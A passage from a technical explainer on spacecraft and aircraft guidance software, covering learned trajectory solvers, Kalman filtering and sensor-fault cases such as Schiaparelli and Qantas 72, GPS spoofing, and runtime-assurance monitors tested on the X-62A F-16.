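Other Stanford researchers have applied the method to a harder case, a rendezvous in orbit around the Moon. In *Transformer-Informed Trajectory Optimization for Relative Motion in Cislunar Orbits*, Manuel, Takubo and D'Amico (2026) simulated a spacecraft that starts about 170 kilometres from its target and takes six hours to reach it. They required that, if the engines failed at any point on the path, the spacecraft could drift for 24 hours without coming within 60 kilometres of the target, or within 500 metres during the last part of the approach.

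The network is a transformer, the type behind today's language models, and it predicts the trajectory one step at a time. An older version worked from start to finish, so its errors built up and it could miss the target by more than 100 kilometres. In over 60% of 100 test cases, the solver could not correct the predicted path within its limit of 20 iterations. The new version predicts half the path forwards from the start and half backwards from the target, leaving a gap of about 10 kilometres in the middle. That gap is usually larger than the old version's error at the target, but the solver can close a gap in the middle much more easily. With the new version, about 90% of the cases converged in three iterations.

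Across 10,000 test cases, the solver was 1.59 times as fast at the median as it was with a conventional starting guess, but the fuel saving was only 1–2%. Manuel and colleagues ran these tests on a powerful desktop computer, so the solver's speed on a flight processor remains to be shown.

### When the solver runs out of time

A solver can fail because no permitted path exists, because rounding errors build up, or because it reaches its time or iteration limit. The time limit matters in practice on a shared computer. On Astrobee, processor load varied between flights, and so did the number of iterations the solver could complete. The Stanford team had to adjust the iteration limits, the required precision and the length of the time steps. Since each trajectory began with the robot at rest, a slow solution would only have delayed its departure.

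Suppose a similar robot replans while it is moving. Every 10 seconds it computes a path for the next 60 seconds, and every path must end with the robot at rest and clear of obstacles. At time zero it finds path A. At 10 seconds it begins to compute path B and has 2 seconds to finish. Another program takes up the processor, so when the solver stops at 12 seconds, its path still clips a storage locker.

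The guidance software must discard this result because an unfinished solution may still break a limit, even if it looks almost right. The robot continues along path A, which has 48 seconds left, and the control software corrects small deviations as before. At 20 seconds the solver tries again, using the remainder of path A as its starting guess. If every later attempt fails, the robot stops at 60 seconds and waits.

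Path A met all the limits when the solver found it, but it can become unsafe, for example if an astronaut drifts into the way at 25 seconds. The software therefore has to check the rest of path A against the latest state estimate and obstacle positions in every cycle. This check takes far less computing than finding a new path, so it can still run when the solver fails. If the check fails as well, the robot needs a simpler response, such as braking immediately.

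The same fallback protects an aircraft less, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its plan must end in something like a circle through clear airspace. It protects a landing rocket even less, because the rocket may no longer be able to follow its old path to the pad if the wind changes or the engine underperforms.

### Networks that issue commands

A network that turns the state estimate directly into a command avoids this failure because it performs the same amount of arithmetic every time. But it doesn't check whether the command is within the vehicle's limits. Designers can cap the output or add a safety filter that alters dangerous commands. Emami and colleagues note that a solid mathematical basis for stability has often been unattainable for networks trained without a model of the vehicle.

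Such networks can perform poorly in simulated dockings. Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, trained networks by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. In attempts to dock a capsule at the Space Station's eight ports, the networks succeeded 29% of the time. The researchers then trained a different network to predict the capsule's sensor readings after each command, and a conventional planner used those predictions to compare many possible command sequences. This raised the success rate to 53%. At ports absent from the training data, the planner succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 17% for the networks that steered directly. However, the planner has to run its network many times for each decision, which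 loses much of the speed advantage, and a 53% success rate is still far too low for a real docking.

Direct control has worked better for pointing a satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Würzburg's test on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. The network receives 39 numbers, which describe the satellite's last two states and its previous command, and returns a torque for each of three reaction wheels. The team trained it entirely in simulation, using a score that rewarded pointing within about one degree of the target and penalised fast rotation and abrupt changes of command. To prepare the network for differences between the simulation and the satellite, they varied properties such as the satellite's resistance to turning and the noise in its sensors. The last round of training ran for a billion steps, equivalent to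 about 32 years of flight at one command per second.

In orbit, the network ran on a processor of only 40 megahertz and took about 38 milliseconds to compute each command, well within the one-second control cycle. In its first test, on 30 October 2025, an early version took 114 seconds to turn the satellite to its target and hold it within one degree on each axis. In December, the final version did the same in seven consecutive manoeuvres, taking between 44 and 96 seconds. It worked despite faults that were not in the simulation, including wheels that did not respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on.

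InnoCube has no star tracker, so Djebko and colleagues measured its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings. The network could bring the measured error close to zero, but these measurements could not establish exactly where the satellite was pointing. The comparison with the satellite's conventional controller does not show that learning is the better method, because the designers had not tuned that controller for high performance.

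An earlier project on the European satellite OPS-SAT sent wheel-speed commands in orbit, but its learned controller did not respond to the satellite's motion. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, discusses two in-orbit demonstrations that went further, one on InnoCube and one on Astrobee. Two papers describe the Astrobee test, so it could easily be counted twice.

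Conventional software capped the speed and acceleration of InnoCube's wheels, and would have switched the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second. The satellite would then have tumbled until an operator reset it, which was acceptable because it has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. An aircraft or a landing rocket would need another controller ready to take over.

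## How a vehicle estimates its position and detects false readings

Navigation software combines several sensors because no single sensor can keep the state estimate accurate. Gyroscopes and accelerometers respond almost instantly, but their small errors add up. Satellite navigation doesn't drift, but an aircraft can lose the signal or receive a false one. The software needs rules for how much weight to give each reading and when to ignore one.

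### Predicting and correcting

Vehicles usually estimate their position with a Kalman filter, a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and the Apollo spacecraft used on their way to the Moon. The filter predicts the new state from the old one and the equations of motion, corrects the prediction with a measurement, and repeats. It also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, usually as a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error.

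Suppose a lander is descending at 50 metres per second, and its computer estimates its height at 1,000 metres with a standard deviation of 8 metres. One second later, the predicted height is 950 metres. Uneven thrust and other disturbances add an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 metres. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the prediction, *P*, is 8² + 6² = 100, and its standard deviation is 10 metres.

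The radar now reads 962 metres. Its standard deviation is 5 metres, so its variance, *R*, is 25. The filter calculates a gain,

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*) = 100/125 = 0.8,

and moves the prediction that fraction of the way towards the reading:

950 + 0.8 × (962 − 950) = 959.6 metres.

The new variance is (1 − *K*)*P* = 20, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the radar alone. A real filter does the same arithmetic with matrices, so a reading of one quantity can also correct the estimate of another. For example, a series of height readings corrects the estimated rate of descent.

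### Rejecting a reading

The correction works only if the reading is roughly right. If a glitch made the radar read 1,250 metres, the filter would raise its estimate by 240 metres, so the software tests each reading before using it. The difference between reading and prediction should have a variance of *P* + *R* = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11 metres. A common rule discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, here about 34 metres. It would keep the reading of 962 metres but discard the one of 1,250. The rule also discards about one correct reading in 370, but this does little harm because another arrives soon afterwards.

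The test becomes dangerous when the prediction is wrong, because it then rejects the correct readings that would fix the estimate. The filter's estimated uncertainty grows while it receives no corrections, which gradually widens the limit until a correct reading passes. In the example, the variance grows by 36 square metres each second, so the filter would need nearly eight hours to accept a correct reading 3,000 metres from its prediction. A filter that also allowed for errors in speed would recover sooner, but might still be too slow for a landing, which lasts only minutes.

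The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the lander's software rejected correct altitude readings. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129* that the rangefinder was correct. But ispace (2023) found that the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and excluded the altitude readings from then on. The lander slowed to its planned touchdown speed of less than one metre per second while still about five kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

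The engineers had included the filter to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. They had moved the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and their simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. In response, ispace revised the software and simulated a wider range of landings. Its second lander crashed in June 2025 because the rangefinder delivered valid readings too late.

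Designers can reduce the danger by treating a long run of rejected readings as evidence against the prediction, particularly if the readings agree with one another. The software can then check both the prediction and the readings against another sensor or a terrain map before discarding either.

### Matching the ground to a map

The Perseverance rover used a map to correct its position during its descent to Mars. Mars has no satellite navigation, and the spacecraft's inertial sensors could only add up its movements from a starting position engineers had estimated before it entered the atmosphere. By the time it was under its parachute, its position estimate could have been wrong by up to 3.2 kilometres. Its landing area in Jezero Crater contained cliffs, boulders and sand, so an error that large could have ended the mission.

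Terrain-relative navigation reduced the error in these steps:

1. Before the landing, engineers made a map from pictures taken in orbit and marked which patches of ground were safe.
2. After the heat shield fell away, at a height of about 4.2 kilometres, a camera began to photograph the ground. The computer used the estimated orientation and height to adjust for the difference in viewpoint between the photographs and the map.
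3. It searched a wide area of the map for a few large patches from the first photographs. This removed most of the initial error.
4. It then matched many smaller patches in later photographs, discarded matches that disagreed with the rest, and combined the others with the inertial measurements in a Kalman filter.
5. From the resulting position, the computer selected the safest spot within reach. The rover's descent stage separated from the parachute and flew there on its engines.

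The designers required a position estimate accurate to 40 metres within about ten seconds. The rover landed about 5 metres from the spot the computer had selected.

Engineers had marked the hazards on the same map that the computer used for matching, so an error in the map's coordinates would have done little harm. If the whole map had been 100 metres too far east, the rover's estimated position and the marked boulders would have shifted together. But the rover could not have avoided a boulder missing from the map.

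The method also needs sunlight and ground with recognisable features. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which arrived with Perseverance, used a simpler technique that tracked features from one picture to the next. Its last flight, in January 2024, was over nearly featureless sand. Investigators concluded that poor tracking probably left it moving sideways too fast at touchdown, which damaged its rotor blades.

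### Using other satellites as landmarks

A spacecraft can work out its position in orbit by observing other satellites. In August 2026 NASA announced that its Starling mission, a group of four small satellites, had determined its orbit this way without GPS. The experiment, called FALCON, ran software from the Stanford spin-off EraDrive on Starling's star trackers, the cameras that satellites normally use to work out which way they are pointing. The software used the background stars to find the camera's orientation, then matched moving points of light to a catalogue of about 20,000 satellites and pieces of debris, and used the identified objects to calculate Starling's orbit.

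A camera measures direction but not distance, so one sighting places the satellite only somewhere along a line. Sightings of several objects, or of one object over time, narrow down the satellite's position because every object follows the laws of orbital motion. An angular error of 20 arcseconds, about a two-hundredth of a degree, corresponds to roughly 100 metres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Errors in the public catalogue can matter more, since its positions are often wrong by a kilometre or more.

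In separate tests, FALCON improved the catalogue itself, refining the orbits of more than 200 objects over three days without help from operators. NASA says the resulting predictions were better than those from the ground. Navigating by the catalogue while also correcting it would require care, because an error in the catalogue would shift the satellite's estimate of its own orbit, which could then distort its corrections.

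The announcement gives no error in metres for Starling's own orbit, so it shows that the method works but not which missions could rely on it. An earlier experiment on the same satellites, described in NASA's *What is Starling*, estimated the group's orbits using only star-tracker measurements between the satellites. That approach may suit the Moon better, because there are far fewer catalogued objects to look for there. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment* that NASA has extended the Starling mission until at least 2028.

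### Jamming and spoofing

Aircraft near the ground usually have satellite navigation, but the signals are extremely weak after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres. A jammer transmits noise that blocks them, so the receiver cannot calculate its position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position or time. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from about 300 at the start of the year. Most of it happened near conflict zones, where armed forces use spoofing against drones and missiles.

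Jamming is usually easier to handle than spoofing because a jammed receiver reports that it has no position, while a spoofed one may continue to report a false position as valid. During jamming, the aircraft can continue on its inertial sensors, whose error may grow by up to two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) an hour.

Receivers have long checked satellites against one another. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position, because it must solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. With a fifth signal, it can detect that one is inconsistent with the rest, and with a sixth, it can identify and exclude the inconsistent one. Engineers designed this check to catch a faulty satellite, and it offers little protection against a spoofer that imitates all the signals consistently.

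Comparing satellite readings with the inertial sensors will catch a crude attack, such as one that moves the satellite position 50 kilometres in a second, because the reading fails the rejection test described above. But suppose the spoofer starts at the aircraft's true position and pulls the reading sideways by one metre each second. Each new reading is close to the prediction, so the filter accepts it and shifts its estimate towards it. After an hour the position is 3.6 kilometres wrong, and an inertial unit could drift by the same amount without any fault.

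The comparison also works only if satellite readings have not already corrected the inertial position. Many aircraft continuously blend the two to limit drift. In 2023, crews flying near Iraq reported that spoofing had also disrupted their inertial navigation, and some had to ask air traffic controllers for headings. Spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings, because the warning computer uses the satellite position to look up ground height.

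Ground beacons provide a more independent check. The aircraft measures its distance from two or more of them by timing radio replies, then compares the position this gives with the satellite position. This works over most of Europe and the United States but not over the oceans. In 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that lets receivers check whether navigation messages are authentic. The service makes forgery harder, but airliners need new equipment to use it, and an attacker may still manage to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

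### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

False data can also come from a sensor that works normally but reaches the limit of its range. Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016 after this happened. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry he chaired for the European Space Agency (ESA). When the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than its gyroscope could measure, and the gyroscope set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag stayed on, the software treated the lander as still turning at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

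The size of the error depended mainly on how long the flag lasted. The engineers believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when they accepted the unit. Simulations before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. At about that rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have added an error of only two or three degrees. An error of 165 degrees implies that the flag stayed up for around a second.

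The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. Its beams pointed at an angle, so the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical to get the height. With an estimated angle of 165 degrees, whose cosine is −0.97, a distance of 4 kilometres becomes a height of −3.9 kilometres.

A consistency check detected that the radar and inertial estimates disagreed, but the designers had considered only a radar fault. Because they knew the lander could not land without radar, the software was designed to use the radar readings once the check had failed for more than five seconds. It still converted those readings with the wrong orientation, so it released the parachute early. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit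 the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

The inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks for later landers. Altitude, for instance, cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The radar echoes also showed that the lander was not upside down, because it could not have received them from the ground in that position. Tolker-Nielsen adds that the software could have used the radar to estimate the lander's tilt and might still have landed it. The inquiry also called for better models of parachute motion and for worst-case tests, since random simulations are only as good as their models. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the other weaknesses might have remained in the design.

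### Corrupted data in two airliners

Airliners carry duplicate sensors so that their computers can outvote a faulty sensor, but the voting rule can miss some false readings. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false values. The flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and many hit the ceiling because they were not wearing seat belts.

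The dangerous values were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, the computers compared all three sensors but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two deviated from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through because it arrived just as the holding period ended. If one sensor reads 2 degrees and the other 50, their average is 26 degrees, which would indicate a severe stall. The median of all three sensors would still be about 2 degrees, whenever the spike arrived.

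The faulty unit probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and it marked the false air data as valid. Investigators could not establish what triggered this. Airbus issued new procedures for crews and redesigned how its computers process angle of attack, and the unit's manufacturer improved its self-tests. The flaw in the original processing had caused only one known upset in more than 28 million flight hours, which met the certification limit for an event of this severity. Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the flaw unless someone had thought to try repeated spikes at that interval.

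The cause of the more recent Airbus incident is less certain. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down, and 22 people had minor injuries. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the US investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

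Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. But Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, said that solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the A320 incident and suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. In either case, the computer should have caught the error. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes two common defences. Three channels can run the same calculation and vote on the result, or the software can store three copies of each critical value and restore any copy that differs from the other two. Daniels suspects that a new function in the A320 software lacked both defences, but calls this a guess.

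Airbus traced the weakness to one software version, L104. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the structure and cause the loss of the aircraft. On 28 November 2025, Airbus told operators to return to the previous version before the next flight. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) allowed three hours of work per aircraft, and by 2 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to CAPA's *Airbus* (2025).

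FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the withdrawn version as designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so removing it also took away some protection. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install other approved versions.

### Monitors that share a sensor

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller receives the same errors. If an altimeter reads 100 metres too high, the autopilot flies too low, and a ground-collision monitor using that altimeter calculates 100 metres of clearance that does not exist. The monitor will then fail to act even if its logic is perfect. A monitor can also cause the danger if its only sensor is wrong, as happened with the automatic nose-down system in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

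A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose each of two altimeters gives a false reading about once every 10,000 flight hours. If the faults are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the faults have a cause that affects both altimeters, such as ice or a shared software error, both will be wrong about once in a million hours. Shared causes then account for nearly all the risk of a double failure, and a third altimeter of the same type would reduce that risk very little.

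Using different kinds of sensor avoids some shared causes of error, but engineers also have to trace how the software calculates each quantity. Schiaparelli's radar and gyroscope worked on different principles, but the software used the gyroscope's estimate of orientation to calculate height from the radar. In an aircraft that blends its inertial and satellite positions, comparing the two may seem like an independent check when it no longer is.

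Independent sensors sometimes disagree when nothing dangerous is happening, and each disagreement can trigger a safety system unnecessarily. With only two sensors, the computer cannot determine which is wrong just by comparing them. It can take a majority vote if there is a third sensor, and it can sometimes rule out a reading that is physically impossible without one. In cruise, the computer may be able to hand the problem to the crew, but a lander a few kilometres above the ground has to choose a reading and continue.

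## Monitors and backup controllers during flight

Checking the sensors gives the computer a better state estimate, but complex software can still choose a dangerous path even when the estimate is correct. Runtime assurance limits this risk by using a simple monitor to check, in every cycle, whether a backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety. The monitor switches to the backup controller before that becomes impossible. The complex software can make mistakes without endangering the flight, as long as the monitor and the backup work.

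### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In one backup design, a high-performance controller does the normal flying, and a simpler, thoroughly verified one is ready to take over. Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to the Simplex architecture, which researchers named in 1998.

The backup only has to keep the vehicle safe, so it need not fly as well as the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that a learned controller may be more capable than the backup, but its commands reach the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

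Some backup controllers perform one manoeuvre and then return control, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. Others take over for the rest of the flight and fly it in a simpler way. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, studied a hypothetical vertical take-off aircraft whose monitor would switch from highly automated flight software to a less automated version, which would finish the flight.

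ASTM first published F3269, its standard for systems with monitors and backup controllers, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft. It divides the system into five parts.

| Part | ASTM's name | What it does | Must engineers be able to trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Complex function | Flies the vehicle in normal conditions | No |
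| Input checks | Input manager | Tests incoming data for consistency before the other trusted parts use it | Yes |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Detects approaching danger and selects who has control | Yes |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes on the commands of the selected controller | Yes |
| Backup controller | Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle in a safe state or returns it to one | Yes |

The complex controller can be a neural network or a commercial autopilot whose maker will not release the source code. A person can also act as the complex controller or as the backup. In one of the standard's examples, a learning autopilot has a conventional backup, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot if both fail.

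According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted monitor, switch and backup controller need the same level of assurance that the complex controller would have needed on its own. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet aviation's strictest development standards. Runtime assurance therefore applies the same standard of evidence to conventional code that engineers can keep short, instead of to a network they cannot trace.

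A trusted monitor must be able to detect danger, and a trusted backup must be able to deal with it, at every speed, height and attitude at which the complex controller flies. If either is missing in some conditions, designers have to add it or keep the complex controller out of those conditions.

Even a small gap in the conditions a monitor covers can account for nearly all the remaining risk. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one such command in a million. A dangerous command then gets through once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the dangerous commands occur in conditions that the monitor does not cover, one gets through every 100,000 hours.

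Runtime assurance also adds cost and more parts that can fail. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Finding the safe set

A vehicle can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. An aircraft at 310 metres is above a floor of 300 metres, but if it is sinking at 100 metres per second, no command will keep it above the floor. The monitor therefore has to confine the vehicle to a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits.

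A fixed trigger height is a poor substitute for the safe set because the height needed to pull up depends on how fast the aircraft is sinking. With the pull-up described earlier, which produces a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², an aircraft sinking at 100 metres per second loses 125 metres before it levels out, so it must begin the pull-up at 425 metres to stay above the floor. At 150 metres per second, it must begin at about 581 metres, and at 10 metres per second, just above 301 metres. A fixed trigger at 425 metres would be too late for the fastest of these descents and needlessly early for the slowest.

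Engineers can sometimes write the safe set as a formula, which the computer then only has to evaluate. Here the aircraft is safe if its height above the floor is at least *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its sink rate and *a* is the acceleration of the pull-up. But for an aircraft that can also bank, turn and approach a boundary from any direction, there may be no such formula, and a table of which states are safe soon becomes too large. If eight numbers describe the aircraft's state and the table allows 20 values for each, it needs 25.6 billion entries.

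Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and check whether the predicted trajectory stays within the limits. This requires more computing in flight but no table, and the next simulation can account for new terrain or a changed boundary. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues used this method in Guardrails, a system they tested on a modified F-16 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

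Let *c*(*x*) be the clearance from the nearest limit when the vehicle is in state *x*. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state that the vehicle would reach after flying the backup manoeuvre for *t* seconds. The simulation lasts *T* seconds and must end in a backup set, a small group of states within the limits where the backup controller can hold the vehicle indefinitely. Level flight above the floor is one example. Let *b*(*x*) be zero or more when the vehicle is in that set, and negative otherwise. The margin is then

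*M*(*x*) = the smallest of *c*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and *b*(*φ*(*T*, *x*)).

The margin *M*(*x*) is the smallest clearance at any point on the simulated path, provided the path ends somewhere the vehicle can stay. The safe set contains every state in which *M*(*x*) is zero or more.

Suppose the aircraft is at 500 metres, sinking at 100 metres per second, and the floor is at 300 metres. The backup pulls up until the aircraft is level and then holds its height. The simulation gives these values:

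| Time after the pull-up begins | Height | Clearance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 500 m | 200 m |
| 1 s | 420 m | 120 m |
| 2 s | 380 m | 80 m |
| 2.5 s | 375 m | 75 m |

The aircraft is 200 metres above the floor, but the margin is only 75 metres. If the aircraft keeps sinking at the same rate, the margin falls by 100 metres each second and reaches zero after 0.75 seconds, at 425 metres. The backup must act by then, so with the 0.2-second response delay from the earlier example, the monitor has to trigger it 20 metres higher, at 445 metres.

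ASTM's standard keeps the trigger separate from the limit it protects. In this example, the limit is 300 metres and the trigger is 445 metres. Crossing the trigger is part of normal operation, but the standard counts any crossing of the limit as a failure of the runtime assurance system.

The backup controller can keep the aircraft in the safe set because each new simulation mostly repeats the last one. Suppose the margin *M*(*x*) is at least zero and the backup flies for one second. A new simulation from that point follows the rest of the path the computer has already checked, then adds one second at the end. The aircraft spends that second in the backup set, where the backup controller can hold it within the limits. The margin therefore cannot become negative while the backup is flying, so the complex controller can fly freely inside the safe set as long as the backup takes over at the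 edge.

Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. Some verify it thoroughly before the flight. Others, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, have a program check each path the backup proposes during the flight and save the last one that passed. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the saved one, as the robot described earlier does when its planner runs out of time. With this approach, even a neural network can propose the backup path, but engineers have to trust the checking program.

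### Switching, barrier functions and blending

The original Simplex design switches from the complex controller to the backup. In each cycle, the computer can simulate one step of the complex controller's command, followed by the backup manoeuvre. It accepts the command only if this combined path is safe.

If the computer checks every half second, the diving aircraft sinks 50 metres between checks. At 500 metres, another half second would take it to 450, and a pull-up from there would level out at 325, so the computer accepts the command. At 450 metres, another half second would take it to 400, and a pull-up from there would level out at 275, so the computer switches to the backup, 25 metres higher than necessary. Checking 20 times a second would reduce this extra height to less than 5 metres.

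Switching between the main and backup controllers is simple to verify but can be rough. Near the edge of the safe set, sensor noise or a gust can move the safety margin back and forth across the switching threshold, and control may then alternate many times a second. This alternation, called chatter, can wear out actuators and make a flight unpleasant. Engineers can prevent it by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition, such as a path clear of the ground.

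A filter changes the command gradually instead. Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure of the margin for which the vehicle always has at least one permitted command that satisfies

rate of change of *M* ≥ −*αM*.

Here *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to what the pilot or complex controller requested.

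In the dive, if the aircraft pulls up with a net acceleration *u*, the margin shrinks at *v*(1 − *u*/*a*) metres per second. The filter therefore requires

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − *αM*/*v*).

Suppose *α* is 0.5 per second. With a margin of 200 metres, *u* can be zero and the filter changes nothing. At 75 metres the filter requires 25 m/s², and at zero it requires the full 40 m/s².

To find the closest safe command, such a filter has to calculate how a small change in each part of the state would alter the margin. When the margin comes from a simulated path, this takes a lot of computing for a realistic aircraft model. Guardrails avoids the calculation by blending the pilot's command with the backup's:

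command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command.

The blending factor *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup does. Singletary and colleagues calculate it as

*λ* = *e*^(−*βM*)

when the margin is positive, and set it to 1 otherwise. The constant *β* determines how close to a limit the backup begins to have a noticeable effect. The following table compares the three methods for an aircraft sinking at 100 metres per second whose pilot asks to continue at that rate, with *α* at 0.5 per second and *β* at 0.03 per metre.

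| Height | Margin | Pull-up with a switch | Pull-up with a barrier filter | Pull-up with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 m | 200 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |
| 500 m | 75 m | 0 m/s² | 25 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 450 m | 25 m | 0 m/s² | 35 m/s² | 19 m/s² |
| 425 m | 0 m | 40 m/s² | 40 m/s² | 40 m/s² |

The gradual methods have to intervene earlier, while the pilot still has room to recover. The designer can make either of them intervene later by choosing a larger constant, but the intervention is then more abrupt.

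With blending, the margin in this dive shrinks at (1 − *λ*) times the sink rate. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set, *λ* approaches 1 and the margin stops shrinking. But *λ* depends only on the margin, not on the pilot's command. Unlike a barrier filter, the system therefore also weakens a command to turn away from a nearby limit, at least until the margin begins to grow.

### Flight tests on an F-16

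The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that it uses to test new flight-control software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the aircraft completed fourteen test scenarios over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

In these tests, Guardrails supervised human pilots, not an AI, and the pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn instead of a pull-up, because the same turn could keep the aircraft away from a boundary on the map as well as an altitude floor or ceiling. The computer chose whichever direction gave the shorter turn.

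In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two limits. The blending factor remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and the factor fell quickly to zero when the pilot flew away from the ceiling.

In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the backup had almost complete control and the aircraft stayed on course. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot pulled hard to avoid the floor, and Guardrails allowed the climb but limited the commanded acceleration to 4 g.

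The aircraft stayed within every altitude limit and geofence, but it slightly exceeded its acceleration limits because Guardrails capped only the commanded acceleration, which the aircraft briefly overshot by a fraction of a g. The aircraft bounced gently near the altitude floor while the pilot kept pushing down, as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup controller. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

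Pilots trying to break a limit test a system harder than routine flying does. Still, there were few tests, and the floor was high above the real ground. A system that failed in 20% of scenarios would pass fourteen independent tests about 4% of the time. Confidence in Guardrails therefore has to come mainly from the mathematics and from evidence that the model matches the aircraft.

AI agents have flown the same aircraft, the X-62A, under a different safeguard. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 such flights in December 2022. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board.

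The safety trips let engineers change the AI quickly. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness concerns. Engineers did not need new evidence that each version of the agent was safe, because the safety trips and the pilot stayed the same.

### What breaks the guarantee

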